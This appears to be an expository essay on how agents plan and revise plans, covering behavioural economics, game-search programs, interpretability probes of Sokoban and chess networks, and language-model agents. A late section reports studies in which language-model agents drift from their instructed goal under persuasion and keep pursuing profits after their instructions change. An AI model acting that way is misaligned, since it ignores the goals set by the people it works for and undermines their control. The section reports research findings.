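Procrastination can greatly increase the cost of a task. Suppose a woman has eleven days to send a parcel. Waiting is free, but the cost of sending it doubles each day, from 1 on the first day to 1,024 on the last. With β = ½, she gives future costs half the weight of present ones, so tomorrow's cost always looks equal to today's. If she waits whenever the two are tied, she pays 1,024 instead of 1.

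Kleinberg and Oren proved that the waste can grow exponentially with the task's size only if the network contains a large version of this pattern, a long chain of points that each have their own way to a common end. The pattern may appear only after neighbouring points are merged. Tang, Teng and colleagues found the exact limit in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014). If the network contains no such pattern with k points in its chain, the agent's cost is at most (1/β)ᵏ⁻² times the lowest possible cost. The network in the parcel example has a chain of 11 points, so k is 12 and the limit is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

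A patient agent with short foresight would also put off sending this parcel. If she looks three steps ahead and ignores everything beyond, she sees that she can wait three times at no cost, so she waits. On the ninth day, every path she can see ends with her sending the parcel. Today is the cheapest day left, so she sends it for 256. The present-biased agent means to send the parcel tomorrow and waits until the last day, while the short-sighted one has no plan to send it until she can see the deadline, and then sends it at once.

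### Five ways to tell them apart

The models make different predictions about what an observer would see:

| Observation | Present bias with full foresight | Short or noisy foresight | Costly patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a switch | towards the better immediate payoff | either way | usually towards the better immediate payoff |
| More complicated choice, same delays | no effect | seems more impatient | more impatient if her capacity is used up |
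| All payoffs multiplied | no effect | seems more patient if she chooses how hard to think | more patient until her capacity is used up |
| Pointing out a later consequence | no effect | may change her choice | no effect, unless it makes caring easier |
| Paying for commitment | only if sophisticated | no, in Gabaix and Laibson's model | only if sophisticated |

**Direction.** When Kleinberg and Oren's agent plans a later choice, she weights all the steps equally, so she plans the route that takes the least total effort. When she reaches that choice, she gives extra weight to the next step only. She can therefore switch only to a route whose next step takes less effort, as when she switches from a next step that takes 8 units of effort to one that takes 2.

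A patient agent who sees two steps ahead does the opposite on the same network. At the start she sees costs of 18, 16 and 10 for the three routes, so she sets out on the third. After one step she sees that continuing would cost another 2 + 16 = 18, while the second route would cost 8 + 8 = 16. She switches to the second route, although its next step costs more.

Noisy forecasts can also cause a switch in this direction. Suppose α is 1 and μ is £50, and the woman can have £40 on day 10 or £35 on day 12. On day 0 her average estimates are £49.09 and £48.85, so she plans to take the £40. On day 10 she sees the £40 clearly but still estimates the later reward at £45, so she waits and gets £5 less. Present bias cannot produce that mistake. A switch towards the immediate reward, which is the kind people usually notice, is consistent with all three models.

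In a second version of Gabaix and Laibson's model, a future event has several parts, and the agent has time to imagine only some of them. The weight she gives the event is the share she imagines. If she can imagine 6 parts of an event ten days away, the weight is ½ when the event has 12 parts and ¼ when it has 24. She therefore seems more impatient about the more complicated event, even though the delay is the same.

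Monkeys that chose between abstract rewards on a screen seemed to discount delayed rewards by 10% per second. The same monkeys discounted very little in a task that had similar delays but resembled foraging. Familiarity with the task can explain this difference, but a fixed preference for early rewards can't.

Results for people are harder to interpret. People choose less patiently while doing another mental task. Gabaix and Laibson cite such results in support of their model, and Noor and Takeoka do the same for theirs. Noor and Takeoka's example with the extra $200 also shows that adding rewards can reduce patience without making anything harder to foresee. A cleaner test would remove the delays. If people make the same errors in a complicated problem that pays immediately, impatience is not the cause.

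Multiplying every cost and reward by ten doesn't change any of the choices in Kleinberg and Oren's model. The magnitude effect, in which people discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, therefore counts against the simplest form of present bias, at least if utility is roughly proportional to money. People may look further ahead when more is at stake, as an experiment by Samuel Gershman and Rahul Bhui suggests, or they may make more effort to care about the future. The magnitude effect alone doesn't show which.

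In the earlier game, where the agent can take 5 or wait for 8, an adviser could tell the agent about the 8 at the start. A short-sighted agent would then plan to wait. A present-biased agent has already taken the 8 into account, so the reminder should not change its plan.

The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Erzo Luttmer tried something similar with older American workers, explaining how much their Social Security payments would rise if they retired later. A year afterwards, the share still working was four percentage points higher. But some of the workers may not have known the rules, in which case they had lacked information rather than foresight. The test would be stronger if people already had the facts and the adviser only drew attention to them.

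Vivid reminders of the future are an even weaker test. Jan Peters and Christian Büchel found that people valued delayed rewards more when prompted to imagine specific future events. Gabaix and Laibson attribute this to better simulation of the future, while Noor and Takeoka cite work by the same researchers as evidence that appreciating the future takes mental effort.

A forecaster who uses Bayes' rule has no reason to commit to a plan in advance. An observer who knows the true rewards can predict which way she will tend to switch, but she can't, because her estimate already includes everything she knows. She expects to judge better later, so she wants to stay free to change her mind. A sophisticated present-biased agent expects to judge worse later and would pay to restrict her future choices.

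Gabaix and Laibson report that most experiments find only a weak preference for commitment and little or no willingness to pay for it. They predict this, but naive present-biased people wouldn't pay either. Real demand for commitment would be more informative, though it would not prove impatience. An agent with a sliding horizon who keeps postponing a growing reward would gain from a binding date, and might pay for one if she had learned this from experience. Showing that someone benefits from losing an option isn't enough either, because a deadline can help Kleinberg and Oren's present-biased agent, and Diasakos's short-sighted agent also did better after losing an option.

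### How far ahead people plan

Experiments at the University of York come close to the test without delays. Each lasted a single session and paid people at the end, so nobody could get money sooner by choosing badly. In Bone, Hey and Suckling (2006), *Do People Plan?*, each person chose Up or Down, a random draw followed, she chose again, and a second draw picked one of two payoffs. One of the trees had these payoffs in pounds:

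| First choice | First draw | Then Up | Then Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 8 or 13 | 16 or 8 |
| Up | Down | 6 or 20 | 6 or 18 |
| Down | Up | 15 or 17 | 2 or 4 |
| Down | Down | 20 or 8 | 8 or 0 |

Someone who ignores her second choice compares all eight payoffs behind each first choice. Up looks better to her, with an average of £11.88 against £9.25 for Down. Someone who plans ahead realises that she will pick the better pair later. Up then leaves £16, £8, £6 and £20, an average of £12.50, and Down leaves £15, £17, £20 and £8, an average of £15. When each set of four is ranked from highest to lowest, Down's payoff is at least as high as Up's at every rank, so a planner should choose Down whatever her attitude to risk.

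More than half of the participants seemed not to plan ahead. In one York experiment with two decisions, 36% chose correctly at the first and 97% at the second, according to a release carried by Wired-Gov (2007). People choosing at random would have been right half the time at the first decision, so many participants must have been drawn to the option that only looked better.

Bone and colleagues also ran a version in which one person made the first choice and another made the second, and both received the same payoff. Over half of the first movers still failed to plan, even though they only had to predict that their partner would take the better pair. Present bias can't explain this failure. Repeating the task four times with new payoffs didn't help, except perhaps when people had to commit to their second choice in advance.

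These people could look up every payoff in the tree, so a lack of information was not the problem. They apparently treated their own later choice as if chance would make it. In terms of limited search, this is a poor leaf evaluation of what followed the first choice.

Hey and Knoll (2006), in *How Far Ahead Do People Plan?*, extended the tree to three choices and 64 payoffs. They arranged the payoffs so that people who planned two choices ahead, one choice ahead or not at all would each prefer a different path. They estimated from 92 people's choices that 58.2% planned two choices ahead, 41.7% didn't plan ahead, and almost nobody planned just one choice ahead.

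The finding that almost no one planned just one choice ahead depends on how the model treats mistakes. In the treatment where the three paths differed, people followed the one-choice-ahead path in 26 of 184 attempts. The model attributes nearly all of these to slips by people who planned fully or not at all. It estimates that people made an unintended choice 10% of the time at the first decision, 29% at the second and 11% at the third. Hey and Knoll conclude that planners carried out their plans almost perfectly, but they fitted the same error rates to everyone, and those rates give a planner only a 57% chance of making all three choices as intended. Some of the supposed slips could be real changes of mind, which the experiment can't detect because it didn't record anyone's plan.

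Board games allow a finer measure. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) had people play a form of noughts and crosses on a 4-by-9 board, where the first to get four in a row wins. They fitted a search program to each player's moves. The program evaluates positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row, explores the most promising continuations first, and sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. They measured planning depth as the length of the best line of play the program found, counting both players' moves.

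Estimated planning depth was mostly between 4 and 6 moves. Among 30 people who played five sessions, depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in all. Their ratings on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength, rose by 90 points, of which an estimated 36 came from deeper planning and 46 from overlooking fewer features. Depth rose similarly among 1,000 users of a mobile app over their first 100 games.

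Players with 20 seconds per move planned about 0.6 moves deeper than players with 5 seconds, but they played no better, perhaps because they also overlooked more features.

The absolute depth estimates are probably too high. Players reported looking less far ahead, and the program often keeps searching after its choice has settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues made it stop earlier, the estimated depth fell, but the increase with practice remained. That increase fits Gabaix and Laibson's view of foresight as a skill that people acquire in a particular domain. They also note that a person's apparent discount rates in different kinds of decisions are only weakly related, which would be odd if they reflected a single taste.

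Lindsay Hunter and colleagues studied both kinds of behaviour in the same people. Those who took longer to choose between earlier and later money were also more likely to make multi-stage plans in a separate task. This links planning to time spent thinking, though a generally careful person might do more of both.

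## Game-playing and control agents that search with learned evaluations

Researchers have to use a person's moves to estimate how far ahead she plans. With a search program, they can set the amount of search, rerun the same position as often as they like, and read the plan from the search. Trained agents of this kind should therefore be a good place to look for the reversals the theory predicts. They search again before every move, and their leaf evaluations are learned estimates that contain errors.

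### Searching ahead and playing one move

Engineers use a sliding horizon in receding-horizon control, one form of which is model predictive control. A controller predicts how a system will behave over the next few steps and works out the best actions for those steps. It carries out only the first action, measures the system's new state, and starts again. The later actions can be decided later because, by the time the second is due, the controller will have a new measurement and be able to predict one step further.

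Suppose a controller has one unit of charge in a battery to sell, and the electricity market has already published prices of £20, £30 and £40 for the next three hours. The controller considers only the current hour and the next, and values a unit left after that at £25. In the first hour, it plans to sell in the second for £30. In the second hour, it also considers the third hour's price of £40, so it waits. A unit left after the first two hours is worth £40, and if the controller had valued it at anything above £30, it would have planned to wait from the start.

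Real forecasts also improve as time passes, and a controller that changes its plan because of a new forecast is not dynamically inconsistent. In *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish forecasts that arrive at every step from forecasts that arrive once per block of K steps, and analyse the second case. Their agent gets a forecast at the start of a block, observes where it is before each action, and works backwards from the end of the block. Because that end is fixed, the agent has no reason to revise its plan within the block. The agent with a fixed end date in the 5-or-8 game was also consistent, but it missed the 8. The block-based agent can avoid that mistake because it also counts the value of what comes after the block.

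Lu and colleagues also bound how much reward the agent loses compared with one that knows the whole future. The loss from a limited horizon is on the scale of γᴷ/(1 − γ). If the forecast has the same error ε at every step, their formula for the loss from errors reduces to γε/(1 − γ)², which doesn't depend on K. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent can collect at most 10. The horizon term is about 3.5 for blocks of 10 steps and 0.4 for blocks of 30, while an error of 0.01 contributes up to 0.9 in both cases. These figures limit the reward lost but don't measure how often a plan changes.

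Game programs more often use Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, searches using the real rules of the game. Its successor, MuZero, searches using a learned model of the game. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) classes both tree search and model predictive control as decision-time planning.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the search in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a new position. A value network then predicts the game's result from that position, and this prediction is called the leaf evaluation. A policy network gives each move a "prior", an estimate of how promising it looks before any search. Moves with a high prior or a good predicted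 result receive more simulations, and the engine plays the move that received the most.

The plan is the line that follows the most-visited move at each position, including the opponent's replies. It has no fixed length, but moves further along the line are supported by fewer simulations. Suppose a program runs 100 simulations, and 70% of those that reach any position continue with the most-visited move. The first move in the line is then based on 100 simulations, the second on 70, the third on 49 and the seventh, which is the program's own fourth move, on only about 12. When the program reaches its fourth move, it runs another 100 simulations from that position. As with a fixed search depth, the program plans the move using a smaller search than the one it later uses to choose it.

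An error in the value network can then make the program change its plan. Suppose the network rates the position after move A at 0.6 and the position after move B at 0.5, but A allows a strong reply that lowers its true value to 0.3. Twelve simulations may miss the reply that 100 would find. In that case, the program plans A but later plays B, even if the opponent has made the moves it predicted.

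### The horizon effect

In the 1970s the chess master and computer scientist Hans Berliner described a failure of fixed-depth search that he called the horizon effect. A program about to lose a piece finds moves that delay the loss beyond the end of its search, and then evaluates the position as if it had saved the piece.

Suppose a program looks four half-moves ahead (two of its own moves and two replies) and then adds up the values of the pieces, with a bishop worth 3 and a pawn worth 1. The opponent has trapped the program's bishop and will take it next move. The program can delay the loss by offering either of two pawns, which the opponent must take immediately.

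| Choice | Loss in view on the first turn | Further loss in view on the second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Let the bishop go | 3 | 3 |
| Offer one pawn first | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Offer two pawns first | 2 | no longer possible |

On the first turn, the program offers a pawn and plans to offer the other. On the second turn, it has only one pawn left to offer, calculates that it will lose the bishop anyway, and keeps the pawn. It has abandoned its plan and lost 4 points instead of 3. With three pawns to offer, it would give away two before it stopped.

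This effect occurs only when the program can postpone a loss but not prevent it, and the leaf evaluation overlooks that loss. If the evaluation subtracted 3 for a trapped bishop, it would count offering both pawns as a loss of 5, and the program would give up the bishop at once. Programmers also reduce the effect by continuing the search while captures are pending. A network can learn to recognise trapped bishops, but the problem returns with any threat it has not learned to recognise.

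### When deeper search chooses worse

In the example, searching two half-moves deeper would have saved the pawn. But in the early 1980s Don Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied artificial games in which deeper search made play worse, an effect that *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) calls lookahead pathology.

A simple game shows how this can happen. Every position offers two moves, and every game ends in a win or a loss. A player wins from a position if at least one move leaves her opponent in a lost one. A program labels the positions at the end of its search as won or lost and gets 10% of them wrong, with independent errors. These are the chances that it then misjudges the position where it started:

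| Search depth | Two moves have unrelated results | Two moves always have the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 10% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 2.8% |

(The middle column assumes that 62% of positions are won for the player to move, which is the share that stays the same from one level to the next. The last column assumes half.)

The trouble comes from lost positions, where both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. The program misjudges a lost position if it gets either of those wrong, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 19%. With ten moves, the probability is 65%. In the last column, the search checks the same result several times, so the errors tend to cancel out. That column is an extreme case because the player's choice never matters.

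Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that the pathology is worst in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluation that takes few distinct values. They found that it could occur in parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah, but did not find it to be widespread in real games. Other researchers have observed it in single-agent problems.

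This is consistent with the earlier bound on reversals, because a deeper search can make errors in the evaluation more frequent but can't make the largest error any larger. In a game like this one, an agent that drops its plan after searching deeper may be dropping the better choice.

### MuZero's plan and its next five moves

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, come close to comparing a searching agent's plan with its later actions. They trained MuZero to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable. MuZero ran 100 simulations before each move.

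They then trained another network to predict MuZero's next five moves. Given only the current position and move, it predicted all five correctly 40% of the time. When they also gave it the most-visited line from the search, this rose to 87%.

The plan is clearly informative, but the remaining 13% doesn't measure how often MuZero reversed its plan. In some of these cases, MuZero may have followed its plan and the predictor made a mistake. The predictor may also have learned to anticipate some reversals, which would keep them out of the 13%. Chung and colleagues note that the agent searches again at every step and may choose different moves, but their accuracy figures don't show how often it does. A direct count would be easy to interpret, because this version of Sokoban has no chance events and the agents always took their top-rated action.

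They also predicted the behaviour of agents without an explicit search by running them forward in a learned model of the game. With an accurate model, this worked better than predicting MuZero's behaviour from its plan. They didn't try it on MuZero, partly because MuZero would have to search again at each simulated step and the model would have to predict ten steps ahead instead of five.

### Plans inside a network that does not search

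MuZero's search tree contains its plan. Another Sokoban agent, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), behaves as if it plans, although it has no search tree or explicit model of the game. It is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, and its main version performs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity, to look for a plan in an agent's network. For each square of the board, their probe takes 32 numbers from the network and predicts whether the agent will later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Across the board, the predictions often form connected routes from boxes to targets. The probes did far better than similar probes given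 only the board.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested probes on harder levels. The probes had F1 scores of 86.4 out of 100 for box directions and 72.3 for the agent's own movements. F1 penalises both false predictions and missed ones. The box probe still predicted at least 90% of box moves fifty steps in advance. The researchers left out the first five steps of each level, when the plan is still forming.

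However, both groups trained their probes to predict what the agent eventually did. If the network regularly planned one route and then took another, a good probe would learn to predict the second route, so high accuracy doesn't rule out reversals. A probe might also do some of the planning itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) limits this in language models by decoding the whole plan at once, so that the decoder can't build later steps on earlier ones.

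Both groups showed that the agent uses the decoded plan by altering the network's activity directly. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route and changed the activity to favour the long one. Depending on which layer they changed, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size had this effect in at most 34% of attempts. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues redirected a box 49% of the time. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually found a better plan and followed that instead, which shows that it keeps replanning.

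Extra thinking time changes the plan too. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 levels. This gave it 15 more rounds of computation but no new information, because the board stayed the same. With more rounds, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later actions better.

This is measured evidence that a plan can change through computation alone, but it doesn't show how often the agent reverses a settled choice. In the 2024 study, the decoded plan also got longer during thinking steps, so some of the improvement probably came from filling gaps in the plan. The clearest changes of plan are in individual examples. In one of Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it reassigned a box to a different target.

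Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving a Sokoban agent six extra thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, though the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. If an agent revises its plan after such a push, it may be too late to solve the level.

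The agent also takes extra steps that give it time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points per step. Its decoded plan is usually poor when it starts a circle, with an average F1 score of 51, compared with 68 at similar times when it isn't circling. The F1 score then rises by 0.96 per step, compared with 0.60 otherwise. When the researchers replaced the circles with pauses of the same length, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. This looks like the costly search in Diasakos's model, except that the agent learned through training when to give up points for more planning.

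The group later found a way to read the plan without a probe. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identified parts of the network that each act as a map of the board for one or more directions of movement. Erasing what 59 of these "path channels" had stored from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%.

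These maps show how the network drops a plan. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases it. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. The network favours whichever path connects to the target first, which is usually the shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues could use this to make the agent take the longer path. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks with the same design.

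Their work also shows how an observer could wrongly conclude that an agent has changed its plan. Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network keeps the second move in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one after the first box has passed. An observer who reads only the short-term channels would see the direction change, although the agent is following its original plan.

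*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also applies probes to driving agents, looking for both the car's own plan and its predictions about surrounding vehicles. But many changes of plan on the road will be responses to other drivers, so a reversal is harder to isolate there than in Sokoban.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela's policy network can also choose a move without tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version doesn't. A probe of the network's internal activity could predict with 92% accuracy the player's best move after the opponent's reply.

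They also found that a single link in the network often carries information from the square of that later move to the square of the first move. In more than 10% of puzzles, cutting this link reduced the network's preference for the correct first move by at least as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 18% would. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead to the seventh half-move, which seems to be near the network's limit. Probe accuracy was lower for moves further ahead. The network also appeared to consider several lines of play.

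Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles the network solves, so the correct line and the network's choice of first move always agreed. Sandmann and colleagues studied 8,648 puzzles in which the two differ. In these "forgotten puzzles", the correct move is the network's top choice in a middle layer but not in its final output. A probe still predicted the later move in the correct line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solves.

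Most of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and the final layers tend to favour safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's activity to counteract this tendency, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. So a network may not play the line that a researcher decodes from it. The conflict occurs within a single choice of move, so it isn't dynamic inconsistency.

They then turned the tree search back on. With a single simulation, the engine plays the policy network's top move, but with enough search it solves forgotten puzzles. The engine's choice in the same position therefore changes with its search budget.

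This suggests how a plan might fail in a real game. Suppose a forgotten puzzle arises six half-moves into the planned line, when it is the engine's turn again. Only a few simulations reach that position, and the policy network steers them towards a safe move, which becomes part of the plan. When the game reaches that position, the engine searches with its full budget and plays the sacrifice instead. The experiment makes this failure plausible, but it compared different budgets at the same position and did not follow a plan through a game.

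### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared the move a trained agent plans for a later position with the move it makes when it reaches that position. It is therefore unknown how often these agents reverse their plans.

It would be straightforward to save the most-visited line from a search, with the number of simulations behind each move, and then have the agent play on against the replies it predicted. If the theory is right, the agent should depart from its plan more often at moves with fewer simulations. Because tree search can involve some randomness, the experimenter would also need to repeat the later search with the same budget and measure how often the chosen move changes.

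She could test what causes the reversals by making two changes. Limiting the later search to the number of simulations that originally supported the planned move should remove most of them. She could also replace the value network with exact results in solved chess endgames. If the agent still dropped its plans as often with both changes, neither the larger search nor errors in the learned evaluation could explain the reversals.

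## How far ahead language-model agents plan, and whether they hold a course

A researcher can set a search program's budget and read its plan from the search tree, but a language-model agent usually has no such tree. The agent is a program that gives a language model a record of the task so far, carries out the action the model writes, adds the result to the record and prompts the model for the next action. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning may cover consequences many steps ahead, or it may only explain why the next step looks sensible.

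### Good reasons for the wrong step

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that step-by-step reasoning amounts to greedy choice, in which the agent scores each available action by how promising it looks now and takes the best. Beam search widens this by keeping several partial paths and ranking them by their total score so far. Lookahead instead simulates what would follow each action and counts the later rewards.

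Suppose an agent has ten possible actions. Nine score 1 and lead to no later reward. The tenth scores 0 but leads to a reward of 100 one step later. A greedy agent takes one of the nine. A beam search that keeps eight paths fills all eight places with actions that score 1 and discards the tenth before it finds the reward. An agent that simulates one further step finds the reward and takes the tenth action. The reward could be arbitrarily large, so there is no limit to how much greedy choice or beam search can lose.

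The example works because the scores contain no information about the future. If they equalled the true long-run value of each action, a greedy agent would choose optimally, just as a depth-1 search does with an exact leaf evaluation. Wang and colleagues don't assume that the scores are this good. Whether a language model's scores for possible next steps already reflect distant consequences is an empirical question that can't be settled by the proofs.

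Looking further helps, but any fixed depth can fail. Let H be the number of steps in the task, k the number of rewards the agent counts (including the next one), and R the largest reward for a single step. Wang and colleagues prove that in some tasks the agent falls short of the best possible total by at least

R × (H − 1)/(k + 1), with the fraction rounded down to a whole number.

Their proof builds a task from blocks of k + 1 steps. At the start of each block the agent chooses between two paths, and both pay nothing for k steps. On the last step one path pays R and the other pays nothing, and then both lead to the next block. The agent sees only zeros either way, and the proof assumes that it always breaks the tie in favour of the worse path. These are its losses in a task of 21 steps:

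| Rewards in view (k) | Steps per block | Rewards of R missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 2 |

The tie isn't essential, because a penny at the start of the worse path would also lead the agent to choose it. The loss would be larger if the first choice were irreversible and the better path gave a reward of R at every step after the first k. An agent with k = 3 would then miss 18 rewards instead of 5.

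In all of these cases, the agent keeps to its plan because it has no further choices within a block.

### Traps in a network of facts

Wang and colleagues tested these methods on questions that an agent answers by following links in a database, for example from a film to its director and then to her birthplace. The links supplied with each question included a valid route to the answer, so missing links could not explain a wrong answer. The researchers kept the language model and the scoring the same and varied only how the agent chose its next link.

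They also tested their own method, FLARE. Before each step, it simulates 16 continuations, up to three steps deep, and uses the language model to evaluate each one as a whole. It uses these evaluations to estimate the value of the first action, takes only that step, and repeats the process.

| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Recovered after the first error |
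|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

A "trap" is an action that has one of the highest immediate scores but leads to a much worse outcome than an alternative. A greedy agent tends to choose such actions, so the first column partly reflects how the researchers defined traps. The definition doesn't affect the accuracy figures. On one set of complex questions, average accuracy was 59.8% with greedy choice, 63.3% with beam search, 66.5% with lookahead and 71.8% with FLARE. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced them to start with a correct action, and all failed when forced to start with a trap.

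This is good evidence that lookahead improves choices, but weaker evidence about how language models reason, because the researchers imposed the greedy rule. Without that rule, a model might have considered the later links.

A second experiment suggests that training can help. Agents carried out chores in a simulated house by giving text commands. An agent that alternated written reasoning with actions succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without a search program. The last two scores differ by less than one chore out of the 200 tested. Such training may teach a model to look ahead in its reasoning, or it may improve the model's sense of which next step is good. Either explanation would weaken the claim that reasoning is not planning.

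FLARE has a sliding horizon, so the theory predicts that it will sometimes drop its plans. Dropping them may be an advantage. A tree search that committed to its whole plan completed 73.5% of the chores, about four percentage points less than FLARE, although FLARE has other refinements that could explain the gap. Wang and colleagues measured errors and recoveries but not how often a plan changed.

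### Depth in written reasoning

Researchers can also let a model reason freely and then measure how far ahead it looks. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) does this for models playing the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues used to estimate people's planning depth. The models looked considerably less far ahead than the 4 to 6 moves estimated for people. Models that searched more played better, and the models that won more tended to consider many first moves relative to their search depth.

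The comparison with people is rough, because the human estimate is probably too high and the figure for models counts only the moves they wrote down. A model may calculate more than it writes, or write out a line of play that doesn't affect its choice.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) uses probes of models' internal states to try to predict the final answer at different points in the chain of thought. On tasks such as parity, where the model must work out whether a count is odd or even, the probes did no better than chance at the start. The researchers conclude that models have a "myopic horizon". But the answer to this kind of task depends on every step of the calculation, so a person working on paper wouldn't know it at the start either. The result suggests that the model had no early plan for its answer, which is different from having one and dropping it.

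### Why a long task is not a deep search

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This measure is easy to mistake for search depth. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the horizon has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. By May 2026 the strongest models had nearly reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

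A model with a time horizon of 16 hours does not search 16 hours ahead. Typing up 500 paper forms could take a person two days, but they don't need to think about the next form while typing the current one. A chess puzzle might take only a minute but require the player to see nine half-moves ahead. On a long task, an agent also sees the result of each action, so it can plan a few steps at a time and correct its mistakes.

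The horizon, meaning the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, can grow without the agent looking further ahead. Suppose an agent fails a task if it gets any step wrong. With an error rate of 0.69% per step, it completes a 100-step task about half the time. If only the error rate changes, falling to 0.35%, it completes a 200-step task about half the time.

Real tasks that take a person days probably require some planning, so a rising time horizon is weak evidence that models plan better. The time horizon doesn't measure whether they keep to their plans, because an agent that completes a task gets the same credit however many times it changed its plan.

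### Losing sight of the goal

An agent on a long task may also stop pursuing its original goal, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated share portfolio. The instructions set one goal, such as maximising profits, while emails and news articles pushed the agent towards another, such as reducing emissions. None of these messages contained an explicit instruction to change goals.

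All four of the 2024 models in the experiment drifted to some degree. When the instructions only stated the profit goal, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, where 1 is the worst. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" reduced the drift significantly. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

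Menon and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted in 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over a portfolio after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. Several models that had resisted the pressure on their own continued GPT-4o mini's mistakes. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal.

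Short foresight is a poor explanation for this drift, because no distant reward had come within the models' planning range. The models had received persuasive messages or a long record of someone else's bad decisions. Arike and colleagues found that drift went together with a growing tendency to copy patterns as the record got longer, and the results from models that took over from someone else fit well with copying as the explanation.

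The same tendency can make an agent keep pursuing a goal after its instructions have changed. In another test, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profits for 15 steps and then rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. If an agent tends to continue whatever its record contains, how reliable it looks will depend on how it started.

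Some apparent drift also came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini struggled to return fully to the goal until the researchers stated explicitly that it had to use the whole budget, including the shares it already held. Each setting had only ten runs, and results varied widely between runs, so small gaps between models are weak evidence of real differences.

### Waiting for the second marshmallow

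*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or eat its marshmallow, which ended the run with a reward of 1. If it waited to the end, it received a reward of 2.

The researchers ran this experiment 84,540 times with eight model families and report that 17.6% of agents claimed the reward early. But the 14,025 early claims they count are 16.6% of the runs. The higher figure seems to be an average over the experimental conditions. The models also differed widely. Of the 13,780 early claims whose reasons the researchers categorized, 4,545 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 15 from GPT-4o mini.

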